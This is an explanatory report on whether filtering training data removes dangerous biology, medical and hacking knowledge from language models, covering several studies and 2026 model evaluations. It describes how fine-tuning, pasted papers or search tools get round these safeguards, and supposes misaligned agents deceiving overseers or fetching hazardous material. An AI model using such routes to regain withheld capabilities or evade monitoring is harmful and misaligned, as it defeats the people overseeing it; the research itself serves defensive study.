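$$8.32 \times P \times D = 8.32 \times (6.86\times10^{9}) \times (5.5\times10^{11}) \approx 3.14\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOPs},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and 8.32 is the number of operations per parameter per token that the researchers measured. The most expensive pipeline, which uses the classifier in both phases, took $2.62\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, or 0.83 percent of that. The weak filter took 0.61 percent. About half of the 0.83 percent went on having Llama generate synthetic data for building the filter, so the share may well shrink for larger models.

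### How much the filters removed

A model can do well on the WMDP biology questions without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. Three other language models scored 50 percent or more when they saw only the answer options, without the question. The researchers therefore made two stricter tests. One drops the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly without seeing the question, leaving 868. The other measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, so the model can't compare the options. Random guessing scores 25 percent on both tests.

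The scores below are percentages from the model card released with the weights of EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*. The last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading comprehension. The extra-weak filter deletes a document only if the classifier rates it as more likely than not to be hazardous. It removed 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents.

| Model | Biology, shortcuts removed | Biology, no options shown | MMLU | Four general tests |
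|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0 | 29.4 | 44.1 | 55.8 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Circuit breaking, no filter | 27.4 | 24.4 | 42.7 | 56.4 |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 30.0 | 23.9 | 43.5 | 58.0 |

The weak filter removed half of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on the multiple-choice test, and about five sixths of it when the model wasn't shown the answer options. Scores on the general tests hardly changed. The weakly filtered model's apparent gain in general average comes almost entirely from one reading test, on which scores varied a lot between models, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering improves general performance.

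A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed many exam-style documents, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned the unfiltered and weak-filter models on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both models gained about two points on the hazardous biology test, and the gap between them remained.

Even the unfiltered model scored fairly low. The researchers stopped training once it reached about 50 percent on the full WMDP biology test, where Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size, scores 72 percent. The guessing formula used for WMDP above implies that the unfiltered model could answer only about a quarter of the 868 stricter questions without guessing.

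The harm to legitimate biology is also less clear than the general scores suggest. The researchers tested the models' knowledge of harmless biology with high-school and college exams, and left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the material they were trying to remove. RMU did its worst damage in virology, and a filter that deletes any document with two virology terms could do the same.

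*Circuit breaking*, the post-training safeguard in the table, works much like RMU, but it turns the activations for dangerous text away from their original direction instead of steering them all towards one random target. The version in the table also trains against a simulated attacker who tampers with the activations directly. It did better than both filters on the multiple-choice test and about as well on questions without answer options. Filtering held up better on average against automatically optimised prompts, while circuit breaking did better when the attacker put sixteen solved examples in the prompt. If nobody outside the company has access to the weights, these scores give no strong reason to prefer filtering.

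### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, using text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Of the several classifiers they compared on a labelled test set, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written guidelines, did best. It scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much of the hazardous text a classifier catches with how often the text it flags is hazardous. It was too expensive to run over the whole collection, so the researchers fine-tuned a much smaller model, which scored 0.94.

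Chen and colleagues also combined the two classifiers, using Sonnet to recheck what the small model flagged. Judging by its test results, this should have been the better filter, but a model trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the test set was at fault, because language models wrote its documents, which may not have resembled real web pages. A classifier's accuracy on its own test therefore doesn't reliably predict what the finished model will know.

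The small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and gave them multiple-choice questions from WMDP. At a medium model size, accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing scores 25, so they compare what each model scored above that:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}\approx 0.67.$$

The 33 percent reduction given in the post's summary is relative to the above-chance score, and the score itself fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points either way, so at the extremes the filter removed between about a quarter and two fifths of the above-chance score. Scores on science, code, prose, mathematics and general knowledge showed no significant drop.

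Anthropic's result is closer to the Deep Ignorance result than it appears. On the full set of WMDP biology questions, shortcuts included, the weak filter lowered the score of O'Brien and colleagues' model from 52.8 to 41.2 percent, a loss of 42 percent of the above-chance score. Their filtered models still scored between 49 and 57 percent on the questions that other models could answer blind, which suggests that much of the score remaining after filtering reflects test-taking skill. For the same reason, the two thirds of the above-chance score that Anthropic's model kept probably overstates its remaining knowledge. Anthropic's unfiltered model also had little knowledge to remove, since by the guessing formula it could answer only about 12 percent of the questions, compared with 8 percent after filtering.

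### Ten thousand steps of retraining

Chen and colleagues left the question of how much retraining would undo their filter to future work. O'Brien and colleagues made this their main test. They fine-tuned each model on the biology papers behind WMDP in two full passes, totaling 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The longest earlier attack in their comparison of similar studies ran for 3,000 steps.

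Every model learned something from the papers, but the filtered models still scored clearly below the unfiltered one when training ended. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small amount of training, and even fine-tuning on Wikipedia text was enough to undo the protection. The same Wikipedia training did not change the filtered models' scores. As with unlearning, training on unrelated material can bring back knowledge that was only hidden, and here it brought back none. This is the best evidence so far that filtering removes knowledge, whereas most methods only suppress it.

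Whether 10,000 steps is a lot depends on the attacker. The run took 17 hours on two graphics processors, or 34 processor-hours, compared with about 15,600 to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more.

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* puts more hope in the difficulty of finding good training material, and cites the $200,000 it cost to make WMDP. That comparison is weak, because much of the money presumably paid experts to write exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and WMDP's papers came from PubMed, a public database. Choosing the right papers does take expertise, though, and dangerous documents may be much harder to find than WMDP's harmless stand-ins. The paper's summary claims only resistance to tampering, which EleutherAI hopes will be enough against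 attackers who are short of data.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the models harder to retrain by teaching them false biology. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the hazardous papers, once with errors that a layperson wouldn't notice and once with constant references to school-level cell biology, and the researchers added the rewritten papers to the training data for the annealing phase. This slowed the attacker slightly on multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it more often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick up hints in the questions.

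*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds a more direct method to filtering. At intervals during pretraining, it adjusts the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker must then train on over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone before the model predicts such text as well as an unfiltered one. The model is small, and a model that predicts medical text well may still be unable to use it.

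Filtering looks less durable in models trained on biological sequences instead of English. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) concludes that an attacker can reverse it at relatively low cost, and recommends controls on access to models and data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo2-7B, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had filtered its training data. A simple probe trained on 37 examples could still predict the virulence of influenza strains from the model's activations, and its predictions were 77 percent better than those it made from a general chatbot's activations. A chatbot is a weak baseline for this task, but the result suggests that the model had learned some of the missing biology from the sequences that remained.

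### What a filtered model can still read

These tests all measure knowledge stored in a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues also tested what a filtered model can do with information in its prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question on each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered them both *closed-book*, with only the question, and *open-book*, with the abstract in the prompt.

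The filtered models scored close to chance on closed-book questions. On open-book questions, which include the relevant text, the models scored nearly as well as the unfiltered model, though EleutherAI notes a small remaining gap and suggests that the best answers draw on both memory and the text. Filtering removes facts from the weights but leaves the model able to read a technical passage and apply it. That ability is spread through everything the model learned, and without it the model would be of little use for science.

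A malicious user can exploit this by pasting in a paper. If the weights are public, nobody can stop the user; otherwise, the company's classifiers have to catch the request. A misaligned agent with a search tool can fetch the paper itself, without altering its weights or persuading anyone to help. The filter prevents neither, because it only limits what the model learns in training.

The agent's task is somewhat harder than the test. The test prompt always contained the one abstract with the answer, while a real search returns a mixture of useful, irrelevant and wrong material, and a model with little background in a subject will struggle to tell them apart. A skilled user can sort this material for the model, but an agent would have to do it alone. Filtering the training data should therefore slow an agent more than a model with a skilled user, although the agent can keep reading for as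 long as its budget lasts.

Circuit breaking covers part of this gap. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking failed the questions even with the answer in the prompt, because the training disrupts the model's processing whenever the subject comes up. But a little fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and the prompt can then supply the facts. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, all of their defences failed, including the combined ones. That is a serious failure for models with published weights. An agent that can't retrain itself can't do the fine-tuning, so combining filtering with circuit breaking protects better against such an agent than against a user who holds the weights.

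In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues played down the search problem in a footnote. They reasoned that if a search tool can find the dangerous material, a person could use the tool directly, so the model would add little. That argument assumes a human is doing the work, so it does not apply to a misaligned agent.

Filtering no longer looks like a good safeguard against human users either. In the autumn of 2026 O'Brien wrote that he had based his thinking too much on the chatbots of the previous summer. He can already program, but still gets a great deal of help from a group of AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He worries that the paper gave a "too rosy" picture of filtering, and thinks it should have led with the finding that filtering isn't enough for open-weight models. He thinks a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from reasoning about the dangerous subject when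 given text about it, and nobody yet knows how to build one that survives retraining.

A company that keeps its weights private can take away the search tool or use classifiers to screen what the model reads. EleutherAI also sees an advantage in the open-book result, because a company could keep a library of dual-use papers and open it only to trusted users. The same weights could then give a vaccine researcher a capable assistant and everyone else a model without that knowledge. A model that monitors other systems might also use such a library to look up what it needs to recognise.

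Without such a library, filtering makes oversight harder than unlearning does, because the developer has no unfiltered original and must train a second model or put the material back later. In this case, however, EleutherAI released the unfiltered model along with 17 others, so outside researchers can now study how a model that never learned a subject differs internally from one in which that knowledge is only suppressed.

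### Which harmful behaviours filtering reaches

Filtering worked for biology but was less successful for toxic and generally harmful text. Two other teams found that, after safety training, models trained without such text were sometimes more vulnerable to adversarial prompts than models trained with it. Both teams speculated that a model sometimes has to understand bad behaviour to resist it.

O'Brien and colleagues got similar results when they tested one team's 1.7-billion-parameter models. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and it was much easier to get to comply by using a prompt full of examples.

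They explain the difference by separating knowledge from *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a developer can delete most of the documents a model could learn it from. Rudeness, or a readiness to go along with a criminal, needs no precise information, and a model can pick it up from almost any text. Filtering should therefore remove scientific and engineering knowledge well but attitudes poorly. They call this idea speculation, and the evidence for it comes from a few small models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

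This matters more for misalignment than for misuse. A malicious user may lack the knowledge to cause harm, so removing it from the model takes away something the user needs. The problem with a misaligned agent starts with a propensity, such as a willingness to deceive its overseers, and deleting virology papers doesn't change that. Filtering can only make some of the agent's plans harder to carry out.

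Chen and colleagues suggest also removing papers that describe how an AI system might deceive people or sabotage their work. They think this could make models both less able and less inclined to behave this way. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities, models are more likely to become less able than less inclined.

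## Filtering token by token, and what happens as models grow

The Deep Ignorance filters worked on whole documents. If a long article about indoor farming mentions food poisoning in one sentence, such a filter must either delete the whole article or keep the sentence. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, instead hid individual tokens from training and kept the text around them. They also trained models of several sizes to see whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

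GPT-2's developers trained the 2019 language model on English documents, yet it picked up some basic French from stray quotations. This is one reason to expect token-level filtering to matter. If a few words on a page can teach a model something, a document filter has to throw away many mostly harmless pages to catch them all.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford lacked the resources to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they tested filtering on a harmless subject that small models can learn. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology, immunology and virology, but left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. The training text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Models trained on the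 ordinary version of the collection did so badly on medical tests that filtering would have had little medical ability to remove.

Rathi and Radford first needed text with every medical token marked, which they made using a *sparse autoencoder*, a program that re-expresses a language model's activations as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name. They used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the medical ones. The researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions, leaving 600.

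The program labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it at four standard deviations above their average. It then labelled a neighbouring token as medical too if any medical feature responded to it at all, and repeated this step until the labels stopped changing. The second rule is meant to capture the whole phrase "insert the catheter", not only "catheter".

Running this procedure over the entire pretraining collection would have taken too much compute. Rathi and Radford therefore labelled 8.2 million tokens this way and trained a classifier to reproduce the labels with much less compute, a step known as *distillation*. The classifier is a linear probe on two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. It needs both because the words that show whether "virus" means a pathogen or a malicious program may come before or after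 it. The best version scored 0.894 out of 1 on a measure that balances missed medical tokens against false alarms, while ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model, scored 0.812.

### What happens to a flagged token

Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. *Loss masking* leaves the token in the model's input but ignores the model's prediction of that token when adjusting the weights. *Removal* also ignores the prediction, but replaces the token in the input with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences coherent, which helps the model learn from the harmless words, but the model still sees medical words in context and may learn something about how to use them.

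Either treatment wastes less harmless text than deleting whole documents. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77 percent of the documents. The document classifier flagged 18 percent of the documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would therefore discard much ordinary text and still leave medical passages in the rest.

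Rathi and Radford compared the approaches directly by filtering between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens each way and training a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. Among models that were equally bad at predicting medical text, the token-filtered ones were better at predicting biology papers.

They also tested their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, on two sets of medical licensing and entrance exam questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on these and roughly matched the unfiltered model on subjects outside biology, though token filtering slightly lowered biology scores. The methods differed more clearly when the models had to write their own answers to common health questions. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering reduced them by less. For example, the model trained with loss masking answered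 that adults get botulism from bullying, peer pressure and social media.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The main scaling result comes from models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which by Rathi and Radford's count span two orders of magnitude. For each filtered model they estimated how much computation an *unfiltered* model would need to predict medical text equally well. If $C_f$ is the computation spent on the filtered model and $C_b$ is the smaller amount at which an unfiltered model reaches the same medical loss, the slowdown is

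$$S=\frac{C_f}{C_b}.$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was a factor of about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. Both slowdowns grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved at medicine faster with scale than the filtered ones did.

Converting the slowdown into model size makes it easier to picture. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Dividing the computation by 7,000 therefore means dividing the size by the square root of 7,000:

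$$\frac{1.8\times10^{9}}{\sqrt{7000}}\approx 2.15\times10^{7}.$$

The token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, roughly 84 times fewer than its own. The same calculation for document filtering gives an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters. Since 22 million is below the size of the smallest model in the main series, the exact multiple of 7,000 deserves less weight than the upward trend.

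The slowdown applies to training from scratch. Someone who holds the weights can instead train the finished model further on medical text, which takes far less compute. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model treated with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many as the RMU model. With every safeguard, larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, but RMU weakened fastest as models grew.

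Nobody knows whether the trend continues in the models that companies now sell, which are much larger than 1.8 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, has more than 200 times as many parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 90,000 times as much computation. Other researchers have since seen the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters, which narrows the gap only slightly.

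Rathi and Radford think filtering could eventually become less effective as models grow, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses or from examples it finds with a search tool. They expect filtering to remain useful even then, since a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject will write down a lot of reasoning, which a safety classifier can read. This helps a company that runs the model itself and monitors its reasoning, whether the threat comes from a user or a misaligned agent.

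Filtering also works better when it starts early and the labels are accurate. Models trained on unfiltered text for the first 40 percent of pretraining lost about 90 percent of the benefit of filtering. The best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11 percent of tokens, and adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate for labeling errors by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but that makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

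### Can a model refuse what it doesn't know?

Several researchers have worried that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous topic cannot recognise which requests to refuse, and the results on toxic text suggest they may be right. A company that filters virology out of its training data would still want its model to decline dangerous virology questions instead of inventing an answer.

Rathi and Radford first trained a linear probe on each model's activations to test whether filtered models could distinguish medical text from other text. The filtered models did only slightly worse than the unfiltered one, and the difference shrank as the models got larger.

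The researchers then trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions. The training data paired health questions that people commonly type into search engines with one-sentence refusals, and ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. The goal was for the models to refuse new health questions while still following other new instructions. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to identify refusals, and repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

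The models trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary instructions notably more often. The models trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Document filtering did badly, because the model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as medical ones. The ranking was the same when the models learned to give a single refusal signal instead of a sentence, although the document-filtered model did somewhat better.

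Rathi and Radford argue that filtering a subject makes the refusal task easier because the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxicity is different because insults consist of familiar words, so the model has to judge how someone is using them. This would explain why the earlier studies of toxic text reached the opposite conclusion.

The explanation also predicts a weakness, which they confirmed by training probes to distinguish neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Probes on token-filtered models did substantially worse than probes on unfiltered or document-filtered ones. A developer could therefore teach a token-filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to teach it to discuss migraines while refusing questions about pathogens. A monitor built from the same weights would have a similar problem, since it might detect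 that an agent had moved into medicine but not whether the work was dangerous.

The refusal test was also easy because its harmless questions were general instructions from which the researchers had removed anything medical, so none were as close to the hazardous material as an ordinary biology question would be. *Mark, Don't Erase* tested that harder case and found the opposite pattern. It varied the share of hazardous answers in the training data that were correct, from 30 to 100 percent, while keeping the refusal examples the same. Across 24 runs, the models that knew more hazardous biology were better at refusing it while still answering ordinary virology questions (correlation 0.54).

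The two findings are compatible, since a model that knows little about a subject can learn to refuse all questions about it, and a more knowledgeable model can learn to refuse only some. For weapons, a broad refusal may be acceptable, especially if the developer gives specialists another model. The experiment shows that refusal training still works on a filtered model, which is useful for controlling what the model tells people. But it provides little evidence about misalignment, because it doesn't measure the aims the model might pursue as an agent.

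### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

A model can still learn a filtered subject from text the filter misses. DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's method for making a model worse at medicine during pretraining, also uses some of the removed documents as negative examples. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and kept the most medical twentieth for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step of *gradient ascent* on these documents, which reverses the usual adjustment of the weights. Gradient ascent tends to damage a model's general abilities when developers use it after pretraining. In DETER, the ordinary training between suppression steps could repair much of the harm.

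The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers an attacker needed before the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Every method except token filtering includes document filtering.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU after filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
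| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering was threefold in the smallest model and grew with model size. RMU added little at any size. In the largest model, DETER reduced biology performance less than token filtering did.

Token filtering fared worse here than in Rathi and Radford's tests. Undoing it took only about twice as much retraining as undoing document filtering, compared with nearly nine times in theirs. The two teams used different model sizes and filtering rates, so neither figure is conclusive. The smaller figure comes from a team with no stake in token filtering, but that team has a rival method, so its result also calls for some caution.

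In absolute terms, DETER's protection is still weak. If a medical paper is about 7,000 tokens long, DETER raised the number of papers an attacker needs from about 15 to about 300, and 300 papers are easy to collect in most fields. Those 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01 percent of the model's pretraining data. In a longer attack, the DETER model also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical exam questions. Glarou and Jaggi left combining token filtering with suppression to future work, and it looks like the obvious next experiment.

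### Filtering in protein language models

The same question arises for protein language models, in a more directly dangerous field. These models train on proteins' amino acid sequences, as a chatbot trains on text, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and several have removed viral sequences from the training data as a precaution.

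Aaron Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in October 2026 in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, and three others removed proteins from smaller and smaller groups of viruses. The team measured how well each model could fill in hidden amino acids, predict the effects of mutations and identify which parts of a folded protein touch.

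Filtering hurt larger models more, as it had in medicine. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without a filter and by only 0.071 with one. On other proteins, filtered and unfiltered models both improved by about 0.23. The narrower filters mostly affected the virus families they removed, so a model doesn't seem to learn much about one family from the others.

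Fine-tuning on the withheld sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size. At 3 billion parameters, this took less than 80 dollars of rented computing time. The computation needed rose with size, from less than half an exaFLOP ($10^{18}$ operations) at 150 million parameters to between 14 and 24 exaFLOP at 3 billion, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They also estimate that undoing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost under 100 dollars if the attacker already had suitable text.

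In the protein study, larger models needed a larger share of their pretraining tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford's larger medical models needed a smaller share. At least part of the difference comes from the set-up, because the protein models all trained on the same 315 billion tokens, while Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more text. The protein study also trained each model only once, and it measured prediction rather than the ability to design a pathogen.

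### Does medicine predict weapons or hacking?

The case for using medicine as a proxy for dangerous biology is that both depend on specialised facts with distinctive vocabulary, and both are close to useful knowledge that the developer wants to keep. There is also some direct evidence, since the filter that Chen and colleagues built worked on real text about weapons. *Bergson* (2026), which presents a tool for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data, retrained a Deep Ignorance model on the biology missing from its original training. Leaving out the 10% of tokens that the tool rated most influential raised the model's error on hazardous biology questions 21 times as much as leaving out a random 10%. Tokens therefore differ a lot in how much hazardous biology they teach, as Rathi and Radford assumed for medicine.

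*Bergson* measures which tokens improve the score, while Rathi and Radford's classifier finds tokens that are about medicine. These can be different tokens, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential text might pass their filter because nothing in it looks medical. This is a greater concern for weapons, where part of the skill may come from ordinary chemistry or engineering.

Medicine is also an unusually large target. It makes up a substantial part of an educational web collection, so a filter can miss a fair amount and still remove most of what a small model would have learned. Weapons knowledge is rarer and so easier to remove, but a few missed documents could be a large share of the total, and a frontier model needs fewer examples to learn from. Which effect is stronger probably depends on scale, and the experiments so far are too small to settle the question.

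Hacking is harder to filter because a model can work much of it out by reading code closely, which it also has to do to fix bugs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether filtering can limit abilities closely entwined with beneficial ones, with offensive and defensive cybersecurity as the example. Another open question in the paper is whether dangerous skills can emerge from harmless data that a filter has approved. For hacking, they quite likely can, and a token filter strict enough to prevent that would ruin the model's ability to program.

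## Leaving out hacking skills: Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026, two companies applied a milder measure than pretraining data filtering to models they sell. Anthropic did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and it keeps the weights private. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, removed security material from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro and then published the weights. Both companies still trained heavily on programming, so these cases give some idea of how much hacking skill a model picks up from learning to program.

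The companies acted on the training that follows pretraining. Developers now do much of this by *reinforcement learning* on practice tasks. The model attempts a task, such as repairing faulty software, a program checks the result, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A developer who doesn't want to teach hacking can leave out the tasks that involve breaking into software. This takes much less work than searching hundreds of millions of documents for dangerous passages.

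Breaking into software usually takes two steps. An attacker first finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw such as a program writing data outside its own memory. The attacker then builds an *exploit*, code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its authors never intended. The most serious exploits allow *arbitrary code execution*, which means the attacker can run any program on the target machine. Defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, but they can often fix one without building an exploit for it.

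### Anthropic's Opus models

Anthropic first reported holding back hacking skill in April 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.7. A week earlier, it had announced that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, would go only to a limited group because of its cybersecurity capabilities. Opus 4.7 was for everyone, and Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The announcement did not explain the method or give the size of the effect, so it provides little evidence about whether such efforts work.

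Anthropic described a different approach for Opus 5, which it released on 24 July. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and any skill the model shows there probably comes from general improvement. Anthropic withheld training in this case rather than removing skills from the model.

The system card compares Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the Anthropic model with the strongest hacking skills. Anthropic ran these tests with its safety classifiers switched off, so they measure what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

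- **OSS-Fuzz** uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model gets a fully patched program and no hint about where a flaw might be, and has to find a flaw and build as much of an exploit as it can.
- **Firefox 147** gives the model a set of known crashes in an old version of the browser, and the model has to turn one into an exploit that reads and copies a secret file. The test covers 50 kinds of crash, with five attempts at each. It leaves out some of the browser's defences, so a success would not work against a real user.
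- **ExploitBench** covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives the flawed version and the patch that repairs it, and automatic checks record how many of 16 milestones it reaches on the way to arbitrary code execution.
- **CyScenarioBench** simulates attacks with many dependent stages, in networks with responsive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

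| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model caused at least a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | about 47% |

Opus 5 found flaws as well as Mythos 5 did but was worse at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz exploit counts are weak evidence for this, because 4 and 13 are both tiny out of 830. The Firefox test is more informative. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 made at least partial progress about equally often, in 218 and 225 attempts respectively. Mythos 5 finished 98 percent of the exploits it had started, Opus 5 finished 60 percent, and Opus 4.8 finished 13 percent.

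### How much the missing training explains

Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, apparently because Anthropic withheld cyber training. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic presents the gap as deliberate. Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, provides some evidence that the training caused the gap. Opus 5 scored slightly above Mythos 5 on the index, but the difference is too small to be meaningful. If the two models are about equally capable overall, general ability does not explain why Mythos 5 finishes so many more exploits.

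This is still not a controlled experiment, because Mythos 5 may differ from Opus 5 in many ways besides its cyber training. A controlled test would compare two versions of Opus 5 trained identically except for the cyber tasks.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 matters at least as much as the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Opus 4.8 produced 22 working Firefox exploits and Opus 5 produced 131, which closed more than half of the distance to Mythos 5. Full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic says it did no training aimed at this improvement, so a company that withholds cyber training from each new model should still expect the next one to be better at hacking.

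General progress probably accounts for most of the rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, because the rise is so large on several tests, but the published figures can't prove this. Anthropic's statement about withheld training concerns Opus 5, so the share due to general progress depends on how Anthropic trained Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 had some cyber training, general progress contributed even more than the table suggests. If Anthropic instead applied to Opus 4.8 the reductions in cyber skill it had tried on Opus 4.7, then dropped them for Opus 5, part of the rise may only be the return of a skill it had suppressed.

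Opus 5 also performed about as well as Mythos 5 in one kind of test. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks, where the model starts with a foothold and has to work its way to a target. Opus 5 completed the first network, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts, about as well as Mythos 5. On a second network with basic security measures, its best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but it averaged lower than the Mythos models. The institute judged Opus 5 and the two Mythos models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks.

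This makes sense given how the institute builds its networks, which contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An attacker gets through by exploring patiently, noticing mistakes and linking one to the next, much as a good system administrator does when tracing a fault. Training a model to do long programming jobs teaches most of that. Building a new exploit for a modern browser is a much narrower skill, and Opus 5 fell short there. The networks had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about well-guarded companies.

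### Kimi K3 and what its successor added

Moonshot started from a model that was weaker at hacking, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and came out in July 2026. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it jointly (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the best closed models did on about 20.

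"The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which was enough for the institutes to conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself when someone directs it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this, so a developer who relied on refusals would have had very little protection.

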